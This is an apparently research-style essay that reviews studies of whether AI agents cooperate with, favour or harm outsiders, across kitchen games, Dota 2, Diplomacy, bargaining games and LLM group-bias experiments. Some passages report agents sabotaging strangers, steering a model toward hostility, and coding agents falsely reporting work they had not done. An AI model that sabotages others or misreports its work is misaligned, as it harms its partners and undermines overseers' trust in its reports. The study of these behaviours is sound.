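People who play with the final agent may never play with the saboteurs. In the user study by Sarkar and colleagues, participants cooked with an agent that had learned partly by imitating a set of diverse agents. It imitated only games those agents had played with their own copies, so it could have learned an odd opening move but not the sabotage that follows when a stranger fails to respond. The weaker results of the agent trained without mixed-play are therefore poor evidence that it sabotaged people.

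### Without the inverted reward

If α and β are zero, the objective reduces to J(π, π), which is ordinary self-play. Self-play does not determine what an agent does when its partner ignores a plate, so its response could be harmful or useful. Only the inverted reward favours the harmful response, so sabotage by agents trained with it is weak evidence about how agents trained without it behave.

The Balance Beam results fit this. The first agent, trained by self-play alone, scored 0.384 with the hand-written partner that suited it less. That is well below 2 but well above the −0.656 scored by the agent trained to fail.

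As in Hanabi, self-play agents in the kitchen can score close to zero without any reward for sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues found that this often happened when self-play agents were paired with agents trained by other methods. In their Forced Coordination tests, two groups of self-play agents failed completely with each other, although their training differed only in how much randomness it encouraged. In Cramped Room, the researchers searched for a competent partner that one self-play cook could not work with, and found one that lowered the score from 240 to 4.6. The partner went round the kitchen anticlockwise, but the self-play cook's strategy relied on both going clockwise, so each waited for the other to move aside.

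Self-play would reliably teach agents to sabotage a stranger only if the designer added a reward for the stranger's failure or put the agents in a contest that already rewards them when the other side fails.

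## Outsiders in team competition and in bargaining

Team games are contests of this kind. In the video game *Dota 2*, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019. In training, its agents earned reward for events that tend to lead to a win, such as collecting resources, minus whatever the opposing team earned. A setback for an opponent therefore counted as much as an equal gain for the agent's own team, so the agents learned with a payoff weight, as used earlier, of −1 on the other team.

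This alone doesn't make the agents hostile, because in *Dota 2* an opponent's loss also helps an agent win. But it gives them constant practice at harming someone, and it's reasonable to wonder how they would treat outsiders who are not opponents.

### Four kinds of player

A team agent could meet a familiar teammate, an unfamiliar teammate, an opponent, or a neutral outsider who shares the map but whose fortunes don't affect the result. OpenAI Five trained with only familiar teammates and opponents. Copies of a single network controlled all five heroes on a team. They played against the same network in 80% of games and against older versions of it in the other 20%.

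| Other player | Present in training? | Behaviour that training rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar teammate | In every game | Helping |
| Unfamiliar teammate | No | None in particular |
| Opponent | In every game | Harming |
| Neutral outsider | No | None in particular |

The game's rules make it clear that an agent should work with an unfamiliar teammate, since they win or lose together, though it may lack the practice to do this well, as in the kitchen. It is less clear how an agent should treat a neutral outsider. Suppose one agent attacks every player marked as an opponent, while another attacks everyone who isn't a teammate. In a game with two teams, both agents attack the same players and earn the same reward. If a neutral player joins, the first agent leaves them alone and the second attacks. Training gave no reason to prefer either approach, so the outcome depends on details such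 as whether the neutral player looks like an opponent.

Some games don't give the agent a way to represent a neutral player. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) introduces a combat game for testing team agents, in which an agent's inputs describe every other player as an ally or an enemy. A designer who added a bystander would have to label it as one of the two or invent a third label that the agent had never seen. The developers plan to add neutral camps that give a temporary advantage, but an agent that attacked a camp for the advantage would not be showing hostility.

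Every player in these games belongs to one of two teams, so the results are weak evidence of how agents treat neutral outsiders. An experimenter could add a bystander, penalize the agent slightly for attacking it, and compare the bystander's results with those it gets when the agent is frozen. The experimenter could also vary the bystander's appearance to check whether the agent had mistaken it for an opponent.

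### Human teammates in Capture the Flag

There is more evidence about unfamiliar teammates. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in teams of two. A player scores by taking the other team's flag and carrying it home, and can tag opponents to send them back to their base. Teammates and opponents for each game came from the same population and usually had similar skill, and the maps changed between games. So these agents trained with more varied teammates than OpenAI Five did, but never with a human.

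Each agent also had its own internal reward, which put a value on 13 events involving itself, its teammate or its opponents. A process resembling evolution adjusted these values to produce more wins. Late in training, the agents' reward for tagging an opponent had about doubled, as had their penalty for an opponent capturing the flag. Because tagging was itself rewarded, an agent might keep tagging opponents when this no longer helped it win, which would be closer to hostility. Jaderberg and colleagues did not test this directly. The agents could evidently work together without opponents, since in a version with none, two copies of an agent collected 37 flags per match, compared with 44 for agents trained specifically for that version.

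In the tests with people, 40 participants played in randomly mixed teams. They couldn't talk to each other and weren't told which kinds of agent they were playing with. Teams of two humans averaged 16 fewer captures per game than teams of two agents. Humans beat a team of two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won 5% of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents can cooperate with teammates they have never seen.

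I'd be wary of reading much into the 5%.

Two equally good pairs of agents would each win about half their games, so replacing one agent with a human turned an evenly matched team into one that rarely won. This is partly because the humans were weaker players. The agents hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans, and responded to a newly visible opponent in about 258 milliseconds, compared with 559. A human with an agent teammate may also do better than two humans because of the agent's individual ability and not because it coordinates well with people, a point Carroll and colleagues made about the success of mixed teams in both Capture the Flag and *Dota 2*.

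The skill ratings in the Capture the Flag study can't settle the matter, because they assume that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. If players i and j face players k and l, and s is a player's rating, then

P(i and j win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(sᵢ + sⱼ − sₖ − sₗ)/400)).

This formula has no term for how well i and j work together, so a player who excels individually and one who makes teammates play better could have the same rating.

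### Human teammates in *Dota 2*

OpenAI Five had practised only with copies of itself, so playing with a human teammate should have been harder. OpenAI writes on its website that it had considered a cooperative match at a major tournament but assumed this would need dedicated training. The company was "very surprised this worked as well as it did". Its testers felt supported by their AI teammates and enjoyed the games.

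This is some evidence that learning to fight opponents doesn't make an agent treat every outsider as an opponent. It is weaker evidence of good coordination, because a few players as strong as OpenAI Five's could probably win many games even with a teammate who contributed little. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 public games against human teams, counting games that the humans abandoned.

### One stranger in a team of five

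Hawili and colleagues better separate skill from coordination by changing one team member and keeping the rest fixed. Their game has five roles, including a Mage who does heavy damage from a distance and a Priest who heals. They took the strongest of six trained teams and replaced one member at a time with an agent trained for the same role by another method. Every version of the team played the same nine opponents, 200 times each, from the same starting positions.

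Of the 25 trained strangers, 24 made the team worse, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game, in a game where 20 points can win. Four of them made the team lose more often than it won. Some strangers may have been weaker players, but position mattered a great deal. Within each role, the strangers who stood farther from their teammates tended to hurt the team more.

The Priest also gave 19 of the 20 strangers in other roles less healing, relative to the damage they took, than it gave the agents they replaced. Healing only works at short range, and the four original agents had learned to stand in places that suited their usual teammate. They didn't adjust when a stranger stood somewhere different, but they weren't moving away from the stranger either, since they stayed within 0.12 map units of their usual positions. A spectator might conclude that the Priest was neglecting outsiders, but its inputs label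 a stranger as an ally, like any other teammate.

A human expert who had designed the game also played three games as the Mage with four of these agents. The team won two, by margins typical of the agents' own games, but on a scale from 1 to 7 the expert rated trust, predictability and the smoothness of the teamwork at 1, and their own share of the work at 7. This is one person's opinion of three games, but it shows how a team can get a respectable result despite a poor partnership, as Carroll and colleagues had suspected.

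### Diplomacy among strangers

Conventions can also matter between opponents who sometimes have to cooperate. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. All players give their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version they can't send messages, so they have to form alliances through their moves alone.

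Suppose two players want to attack a third in a game that only one player can win outright. They face a small coordination problem, because one has to move a unit in while the other supports it with an order that matches the move exactly. It may not matter much who does which, but if both move or both support, the attack fails.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. They tested it in games with one agent of one kind and six of another. If all seven players were equally good, the lone agent would score 1/7, or about 14.3%. In the table, SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games, and the "human-start agent" began with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play.

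| Lone agent | Other six players | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA did not score above 14.3% among six SearchBots, and a lone SearchBot did not do well among six DORAs, so DORA was neither simply better nor simply worse than SearchBot. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the groups had probably settled into different equilibria, meaning sets of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium can work well among players who share it and badly for a newcomer who follows another. The two DORA runs support this conclusion, because they used the same method with different random seeds and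 still did badly when they played each other.

DORA's way of choosing moves makes such clashes likely. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that DORA uses its own network to suggest plausible orders for all the players, then looks for an equilibrium among those orders. It therefore plans as if strangers will choose from the sort of orders that a copy of itself would consider. The kitchen planner that assumed an efficient partner had a similar flaw.

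The mistake does less harm when there is nobody to ally with. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, a DORA agent averaged 87% against top human players over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck.

The scores are also consistent with the six DORAs ganging up on the outsider. When a lone SearchBot gets 1.1%, the DORAs average about 16.5% each, so each gains roughly 2 percentage points over an equal seven-way split. Testing whether they single out the SearchBot would require comparing how often they attack it with how often they attack a copy of themselves in the same position. Even if they attacked the SearchBot more, that wouldn't establish hostility, because a player who can't find allies is a good target for anyone who wants to win.

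### Two fair solutions that clash

Players in Diplomacy often don't mind which workable plan they follow, but in a bargaining problem, everyone prefers some agreement to none and they disagree about which is best. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple example in which two players each choose A or B. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

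| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent that wants the largest total prefers A, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. An agent that wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible prefers B, because that player gets 2 instead of 1. An agent that wants the largest product of the payoffs prefers to choose between A and B by tossing a coin that both players can see. The product is 4 for either option, but the coin toss gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where independently trained agents follow incompatible principles like these.

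If player 1 follows the total and player 2 follows the minimum, player 1 insists on A and player 2 insists on B, and both get nothing. Selfishness could explain this failure, because each insists on the option that is better for itself. If they swap principles, player 1 insists on B and player 2 insists on A, and they still get nothing. Selfishness cannot explain this second failure, because each player would get twice as much from the option it rejects.

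When the game is repeated, players can punish each other. If player 1 wants to enforce A, it has to make player 2 regret choosing B. Player 2 can get at most 1 if player 1 always chooses A, but can get 2 if player 1 always chooses B. So player 1's harshest fixed choice is A, which it was going to choose anyway. Likewise, player 2's harshest fixed choice is B. An observer who sees them repeatedly fail to coordinate therefore can't tell whether they are punishing each other or just sticking to their principles.

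### Punishing a stranger for following another norm

Stastny and colleagues tested such clashes with agents based on tit-for-tat. Each agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen measure of joint welfare, and a second policy that minimises the other player's reward. It normally follows the cooperative policy and tracks how much the other player gains by departing from it. When it detects a defection, it switches to the second policy for a while.

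In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simple coin-collecting game, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs generally cooperated. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse with strangers who had the same welfare measure and much worse with those who had a different one. Agents can also fail to coordinate when no designer has chosen conflicting principles. With another learning method, which had no explicit welfare measure, agents trained separately on the A-or-B game settled on different options and then failed to coordinate when paired.

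In the A-or-B game, the tit-for-tat agents had no way to respond to the other norm, but they didn't classify it as defection. Agents did punish each other in the second bargaining game, where two players move around a grid with two coins on it. They can take the Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, which benefits one player more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can take the Disagreement coin. Always sharing the Cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff, but a norm that also penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take the Disagreement coin. An agent whose norm counts only the total payoff treats this as cheating and punishes the other player.

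While it punishes, the agent is trying to lower the stranger's reward, so it has the same aim as a hostile agent. But like the unforgiving agents described earlier, it would punish a copy of itself for doing what the stranger did. The agent can also punish just by waiting, leaving its own coin on the grid so that nobody collects anything. A frozen agent would do much the same, so this kind of punishment may not even leave the stranger below the do-nothing baseline.

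### Agents that can switch norms

The remedy is to give an agent a set of acceptable norms instead of one. Before punishing, the agent checks whether the other player's behaviour fits another norm in its set. If it does, the agent picks a norm from the set again at random. Otherwise, it punishes the other player. Stastny and colleagues call such agents norm-adaptive. The table gives their results in the second coin game. Each outcome is scored under whichever norm gives it the higher score, and 1 is the best possible score.

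| One player's norm | Other player's norm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Total | 0.82 |
| Total | Less inequality | 0.12 |
| Less inequality | Total | 0.92 |
| Total | Either | 0.69 |
| Either | Less inequality | 0.91 |
| Either | Either | 0.91 |

The clash in the second row is severe, but the third row shows that it depends on which player has which norm. Probably only the disadvantaged player has a reason to take the disputed coin, so there is nothing to punish if that player cares only about the total. Making one of the clashing players flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player it was. The other player was still an outsider with the same norm, which is good evidence that the norms caused the failure.

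A flexible agent, which accepts either norm, ends up following the norm of a partner that accepts only one, so a developer may prefer to train a stubborn agent. But two stubborn agents limit what they can get from each other. Suppose that in the A-or-B game player 1 insists on A and player 2 on B, and that both norms are equilibria. Player 1 can't get more from this clash than the 2 it gets when both follow B, because otherwise it would gain by switching from B to A. For the same reason, player 2 can't get more than the 1 it gets when both follow A. If both simply insist, each gets 0.

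The method also requires the designer to list norms in advance, and it assumes that the agents know each other's rewards. Two agents whose sets share no norm fail as before, and an agent may still punish a stranger whose idea of fairness isn't in the agent's own set.

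## Group favouritism and coordination failure in language-model agents

In the bargaining games, agents failed to coordinate with strangers because their designers had given them different norms. Language models seem better placed because they have learned from much the same human writing, and two models that have never interacted could rely on shared habits. Hayler and colleagues tested this with nine small games that each isolate one difficulty of coordination. They told every model that its score would depend on playing well with independently built partners.

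One of these is the game mentioned earlier in which a player can send a free signal or pay to show the answer. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns both players 10 points and a wrong one costs both 10. Alice can turn on a light or leave it off for nothing, or she can pay 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game for a point or less. If Alice relies on the light and Bob reads it as she intends with probability p, the pair can expect

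10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, so the light is the better choice only if p is above 75%. For strangers with no prior agreement, p is about 50%.

Most of the models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro always turned it on for a cat, which worked well when it played with copies of itself, but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean a dog. In one failed round, Gemini noted in its written reasoning that neither meaning was better, then chose one to avoid paying for the wall, while GPT-5.2 called the opposite meaning the natural one.

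### Failing with a copy of oneself

The models did worse when Hayler and colleagues told them that their partner was an identical copy. This information should let a model use the light safely if it has a stable sense of which meaning is natural. But GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The rest of the time, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games. Hostility to outsiders can't explain those failures, because each model was playing with itself.

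Small changes in wording also affected how the models played. When the researchers called the signals a red light and a blue light, GPT models paid to remove the wall more often, even though the payoffs were the same. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end it early.

Some of the agents wrote a program for the whole game instead of choosing one move at a time. These programs often relied on alphabetical or numerical order. Many matched the cat with the light being on, because they treated each as the first of its pair. Others counted "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they matched the cat with the light being off. In a lever game, one lever paid 1.01 points, slightly more than the others, and another had a big red arrow pointing to it. Two players could coordinate by both choosing either of these levers. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini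 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Human text seems to have given the models more ways to coordinate, but no way to know which one a stranger will use.

Hayler and colleagues tried to remedy this with a short text telling every agent to avoid any signal or division of roles that it could swap for an equivalent one. Other-Play trains much the same caution into reinforcement-learning agents. The text reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made agents too cautious in games where partners need to build up a convention as they play. In those games, the agents kept choosing the safe option.

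### Coding agents that can talk to each other

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 652 programming tasks to test how well agents coordinate when they can write to each other. In each task, two agents receive different features to add to the same open-source software. The features are compatible, but they usually require changes to overlapping code. Each agent works on its own copy, sees only its own assignment, and can message the other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if both features pass.

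Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that did both jobs. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, which helped them avoid editing the same lines. But they succeeded about as often without the message channel. One pair agreed precisely on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values the code should use.

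Khatua and colleagues examined the causes of 50 failures. In 42% of them, an agent was told its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at certain lines and later reported doing so, but the merged code didn't contain the check. The remaining 26% were due to poor communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

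The agents had no obvious reason to act in bad faith, since each was working with a copy of itself and neither gained anything from a failed merge. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training plays a part by teaching models to distrust claims they can't check. This is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them, but it makes it harder to cooperate with a partner whose work they can't see.

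### The first evidence of group bias

None of these agents belonged to a named group. Around 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel found in an experiment that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. Several researchers have since repeated the experiment with language models.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 64 agents played pupils at one school, and each chose how to divide points between two other pupils. When only one of the two belonged to the agent's own group, choices shifted towards that pupil. The shift disappeared when the agents learned that everyone in the other group was human.

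The design can't show whether the agents wanted to help the groupmate or hurt the outsider. They had to pick one of 13 pairs of payoffs, arranged so that more for one pupil meant less for the other. In one set, the best option for the groupmate gives them 19 points and takes 14 from the outsider. An agent that cares only about helping its groupmate would choose this option, and so would one that cares only about harming the outsider. Halevy and colleagues added a second pool to the intergroup prisoner's dilemma because of the same problem. One agent that chose the extreme option wrote that it wanted to support its own group member. This suggests favouritism, but a model's explanation of its choice is only weak evidence of what produced it.

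### Labels and history

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tried to separate the effect of a group's name from the effect of what an agent has seen the groups do. Each simulated society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log recorded who gave what to whom. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions that differed in one respect at a time, such as whether the agent could see the log or the group names.

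Chen measures favouritism as the points given to the groupmate minus the points given to the outsider, so it can range from −10 to 10. The agent has to give away all ten points in the free version of the task, as in earlier studies of this kind, but can keep as many as it likes in the costly version. The label columns below show how much favouritism the group names produced in agents with no history. The history columns show how much the ten rounds added to favouritism when the names were visible.

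| Model | Label, free giving | Label, costly giving | History, free giving | History, costly giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When GPT-5.6 Terra could not keep points for itself, it gave almost all of them to its groupmate because of the label alone, so history could add little. Once it could keep points, the label effect fell from 9.57 to 2.25 and history had the larger effect. The label effect also fell in all twelve OpenAI models that had shown a large one. Chen concludes that the strong label bias in earlier studies came largely from asking agents to give away points they could not keep.

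The wording of the task also contributed to the bias. The free version includes a sentence telling the agent that it receives nothing either way. When that sentence was deleted, the share of decisions giving one person all ten points fell from more than half to a quarter.

Part of the drop, however, comes from the way Chen measures favouritism. An agent that keeps four of its ten points has only six left to divide, so its favouritism can't exceed 6. In a test of this kind, the agent kept about four points and the label effect was still about 2.6, a split of roughly 4.3 to 1.7 if the agent was otherwise even-handed. History can also raise the measure by making agents more generous. On nearly every model, agents with a history kept at most 2.8 points, while those without one kept between 3.4 and 8.7. Some of the history effect in the table may therefore come from agents giving more points away,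 without dividing them any more unevenly.

Other evidence also indicates that history matters. The effect of history grew as Chen increased the number of rounds from zero to twenty, and in some models it was close to its maximum after two rounds. It also extended to newcomers the agent had never dealt with, as long as they had a group label. Nine of the stronger models showed the effect under all four wordings of the task that Chen tried. The smaller models were less consistent, and GPT-4.1 mini no longer showed it when the prompt was rewritten as plain prose.

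### Aliases and scripted histories

After ten rounds, many agents went on favouring their groupmates even when Chen hid the group names. They were recognising individuals whose record they knew rather than showing a lasting attachment to the group. They could still see each individual's handle, such as A4, and look it up in the log. When Chen hid the group names and also gave the same individuals new handles, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

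Chen also replaced the ten real rounds with invented ones. In one script each group favoured itself, in another everyone split their points evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, each group again favoured itself, but of the two people the agent had to choose between, the groupmate had always been stingy to the agent and the outsider had always been generous. The table shows the agent's favouritism after each script, when giving was costly and the group names were hidden.

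| Model | Groups favour themselves | Even splits | Own group favours the other | Stingy groupmate, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Favouritism nearly disappeared when the agents had seen even splits, and it reversed in every model when they had seen their own group favour the other side. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do. This also explains why GPT-6 Astra showed no favouritism in the live societies. It began every game with an even split, so it created an even-handed history itself. When Chen gave it a history of loyal groups, it favoured its own side by 5.61 points. It favoured its side almost as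 much when it could see only what others had done, but hardly at all when it could see only its own past choices.

Repayment could account for some of these results. If an agent's group favours the other side, its groupmates have given it very little, so an agent that treats others as they treated it would also favour outsiders over them. In the last column, this motive was strong enough to override the group's example in the eleven stronger OpenAI models, which preferred the generous outsider to the stingy groupmate. The four smallest preferred the groupmate. But repayment can't fully explain why agents favour newcomers who share their label, since those newcomers have never given them anything.

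The effects of label and history are also harder to separate than the first table suggests. In the live societies, the history records what agents did when they could see group labels. A model that favours its own side in the first round, when it has only the label to go on, creates the example it later follows. The label may therefore be the reason the groups took sides, even if it has little direct effect on a costly decision.

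### Giving nothing and taking something away

None of Chen's tasks allowed an agent to destroy another agent's points, so no outsider could end up with fewer points than if the agent had done nothing. The results therefore measure favouritism and can't show hostility.

The same limit applies to the tests in which others mistreat the agent. In one scripted history, the other group excludes, blames and robs the agent's group for five rounds. This had no consistent effect on favouritism, which rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1. In another, two members of the agent's own group target it while the rest go along. Most models then kept eight or nine of their ten points, even when they could have given them to groupmates who had taken no part. When they had to divide points between one of the persecutors and an uninvolved outsider, they gave the persecutor almost nothing. We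 don't know whether they would have given up points of their own to reduce the persecutor's.

An agent may give little even to those who share its group label. In a version where agents could change groups, the stronger models gave about nine points to an established member of their group and one to a newcomer. The newcomer was merely given less, though its score alone might suggest hostility.

### Hostile acts in a simulated town

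Clearer evidence of harm comes from a study in which the researchers set out to produce it. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, simulated a town of 25 characters, all controlled by the language model Mistral Small. The characters had jobs and personalities, and they planned their days, moved around and talked to each other. The researchers divided them at random into two groups, then repeatedly inserted statements into each character's perceptions and memory that it felt the other group threatened the safety, or the values and traditions, of its own group.

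Over three simulated days, characters who received such statements committed more hostile acts. One arrived late to a discussion, demanded attention, attacked the other group's motives and set out a plan to dismantle that group. Threats to safety had about twice the effect of threats to values, and combining the two had almost the same effect as threats to safety alone. Characters tended to commit fewer hostile acts in the hour after peaceful contact between the groups.

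These acts do more than withhold help, since a character whose meeting is disrupted is probably worse off than if the intruder had stayed away. But the town provides weak evidence that group membership alone makes agents hostile. In the condition without threats, the inserted statements denied that the other group was dangerous, so no condition tested how characters behave when they have a group label and no instruction about how to feel. The threat also gave the characters another reason to act, because someone who believes a group is about to attack may try to stop it without wishing its members harm for being outsiders.

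Abdurahman and colleagues first tried GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which either produced no hostility or refused to write negative behaviour between the groups. They used Mistral because it had fewer such restraints. Their study shows that a language model can play a hostile group member when the prompt supplies a motive, and it suggests that some models tend not to.

They also compared the model's internal activity when it wrote hostile responses with its activity when it wrote peaceful ones, and used the difference to push it towards hostility in new scenes. The average hostility of its responses rose from 1.63 to 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 5. This shows that the model has an internal pattern that can cause hostile behaviour. But they found the pattern by instructing the model to respond with hostility, so it may just as well represent playing a hostile character.

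### A sabotage action that few agents used

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave agents a way to harm others but no grievance against them. Five small language models (4 to 9 billion parameters) used energy whenever they generated text and shut down if they ran out. They earned energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units. In one version, an agent could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone who attempted it.

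The researchers told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. Over five runs of up to 30 rounds each, one agent used sabotage four times when told to maximise its own energy, and no agent used it when told to maximise the group's total.

Sabotage earned the saboteur no energy, so this test nearly meets the condition that the agent has nothing else to gain. But each agent could take only one action per round, so a saboteur gave up the chance to earn several hundred units, which might have deterred an agent that was only mildly hostile. The agents also had no group labels, so their restraint is little evidence of how they would treat outsiders.

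Hansen and colleagues did see subtler signs of self-interest. Before each round, the agents recommended actions to one another. Agents pursuing their own energy more often advised several others to answer the same question while choosing a different one for themselves. Agents who answer the same question correctly split the reward, so this advice tends to reduce the others' rewards. But it may also keep them away from the question the adviser chose, so an agent could give it out of ordinary self-interest.

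A goal that rewards winning may contribute more to sabotage than the availability of a sabotage action. In Gu and colleagues' text games, models attempted sabotage far more often when told to win.

### Cooperating with agents that think alike

An agent might treat some partners better than others because it expects the favoured ones to make the same decision it does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Before choosing, each model received a score from 0% to 100% for its similarity to the other player.

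When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it gave a similarity score, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change occurring by 80%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%.

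The cooperating models seldom wrote about the other player's welfare. They mostly reasoned about their own payoff. A model that expects a similar partner to choose as it does can treat its own choice as evidence of what the partner will do. Suppose cooperating means giving up 1 point so that the other player gains 3, as in the game that Montrey and Shultz used. If the partner makes the same choice with probability b and otherwise defects, cooperating brings an expected

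2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1

points, while mutual defection brings 0. Cooperation is then worthwhile whenever b is above one third. Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound, since the agent's choice doesn't cause the partner's. Kundu and colleagues find that models often reason this way, and that changes to the payoffs mostly shift their choices as it would predict.

Such an agent would cooperate with its own kind and defect against everyone else without valuing the welfare of either group, so its behaviour could easily be mistaken for group loyalty.

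The models' choices didn't always depend on what the score meant. Gemini 3 Flash and two others cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. In some models, cooperation fell when the prompt described the same relationship in terms of differences. For these models, at least part of the effect probably comes from the suggestion of similarity rather than from a calculation of what the partner will do.

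### Identity, conformity or role-play

Agents that had become attached to their group should favour it even when nobody around them does. Chen's scripted histories are the best evidence against such an attachment, because the same agents became even-handed or turned against their own group depending on what they had seen. However, those tests hid the group names when the agents decided. When Chen showed the names in the test with the generous outsider, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o switched from preferring the outsider to slightly favouring the groupmate. A label also produced some favouritism in most OpenAI models without any history, even when giving left the agent with less. Those agents can't have been conforming to what others did, because they had observed nothing.

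Role-play could explain this favouritism. A prompt that introduces two teams resembles many stories and experiments in which people take sides, and a model may continue the pattern. This would explain why labels have a strong effect when nothing is at stake, and why that effect depends on wording. Using the word "team" instead of "group" pushed two models to maximum favouritism in the free version of the task. Role-play might also explain why the pupils in the study by Wang and colleagues stopped favouring their own group when the other group was human, though safety training is at least as likely an explanation.

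Chen points out that a model that only recited psychologists' findings about groups would not favour the other group after watching its own group do so. A model that continues whatever pattern it sees would, and this would look the same as conformity. Distinguishing pattern continuation from conformity may not matter much for predicting what an agent will do, since both imply that it will change its behaviour when the behaviour it observes changes. Neither easily explains why Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own. Something in its training seems to limit what it will imitate.

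Conformity is the best supported of these explanations for favouritism that builds up over repeated interaction, but an agent that copies its group's generosity may also copy its cruelty. The simulated town provides a little evidence against this, because hateful talk in one hour didn't predict more hostile acts in the next. None of these studies ran a more direct test, which would show agents a history of their groupmates paying to destroy outsiders' points and then let the agents do the same.

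## Why a low score with strangers is mistaken for hostility

Without tests like these, someone who suspects an agent of hostility may have only its scores to go on. It is tempting to reason from them as follows:

1. The agent does well with its own kind.
2. It does badly with outsiders.
3. The difference follows group lines.
4. Therefore it is hostile to outsiders.

The premises can all be true of an agent that treats everyone the same, like the cook that sets off in the same direction whoever is there. If the agent's "own kind" are just the partners it trained with, the premise about group lines only repeats the other two. It would add new evidence if the agent also did badly with outsiders it had practised with, or did well with strangers who carried its group's label.

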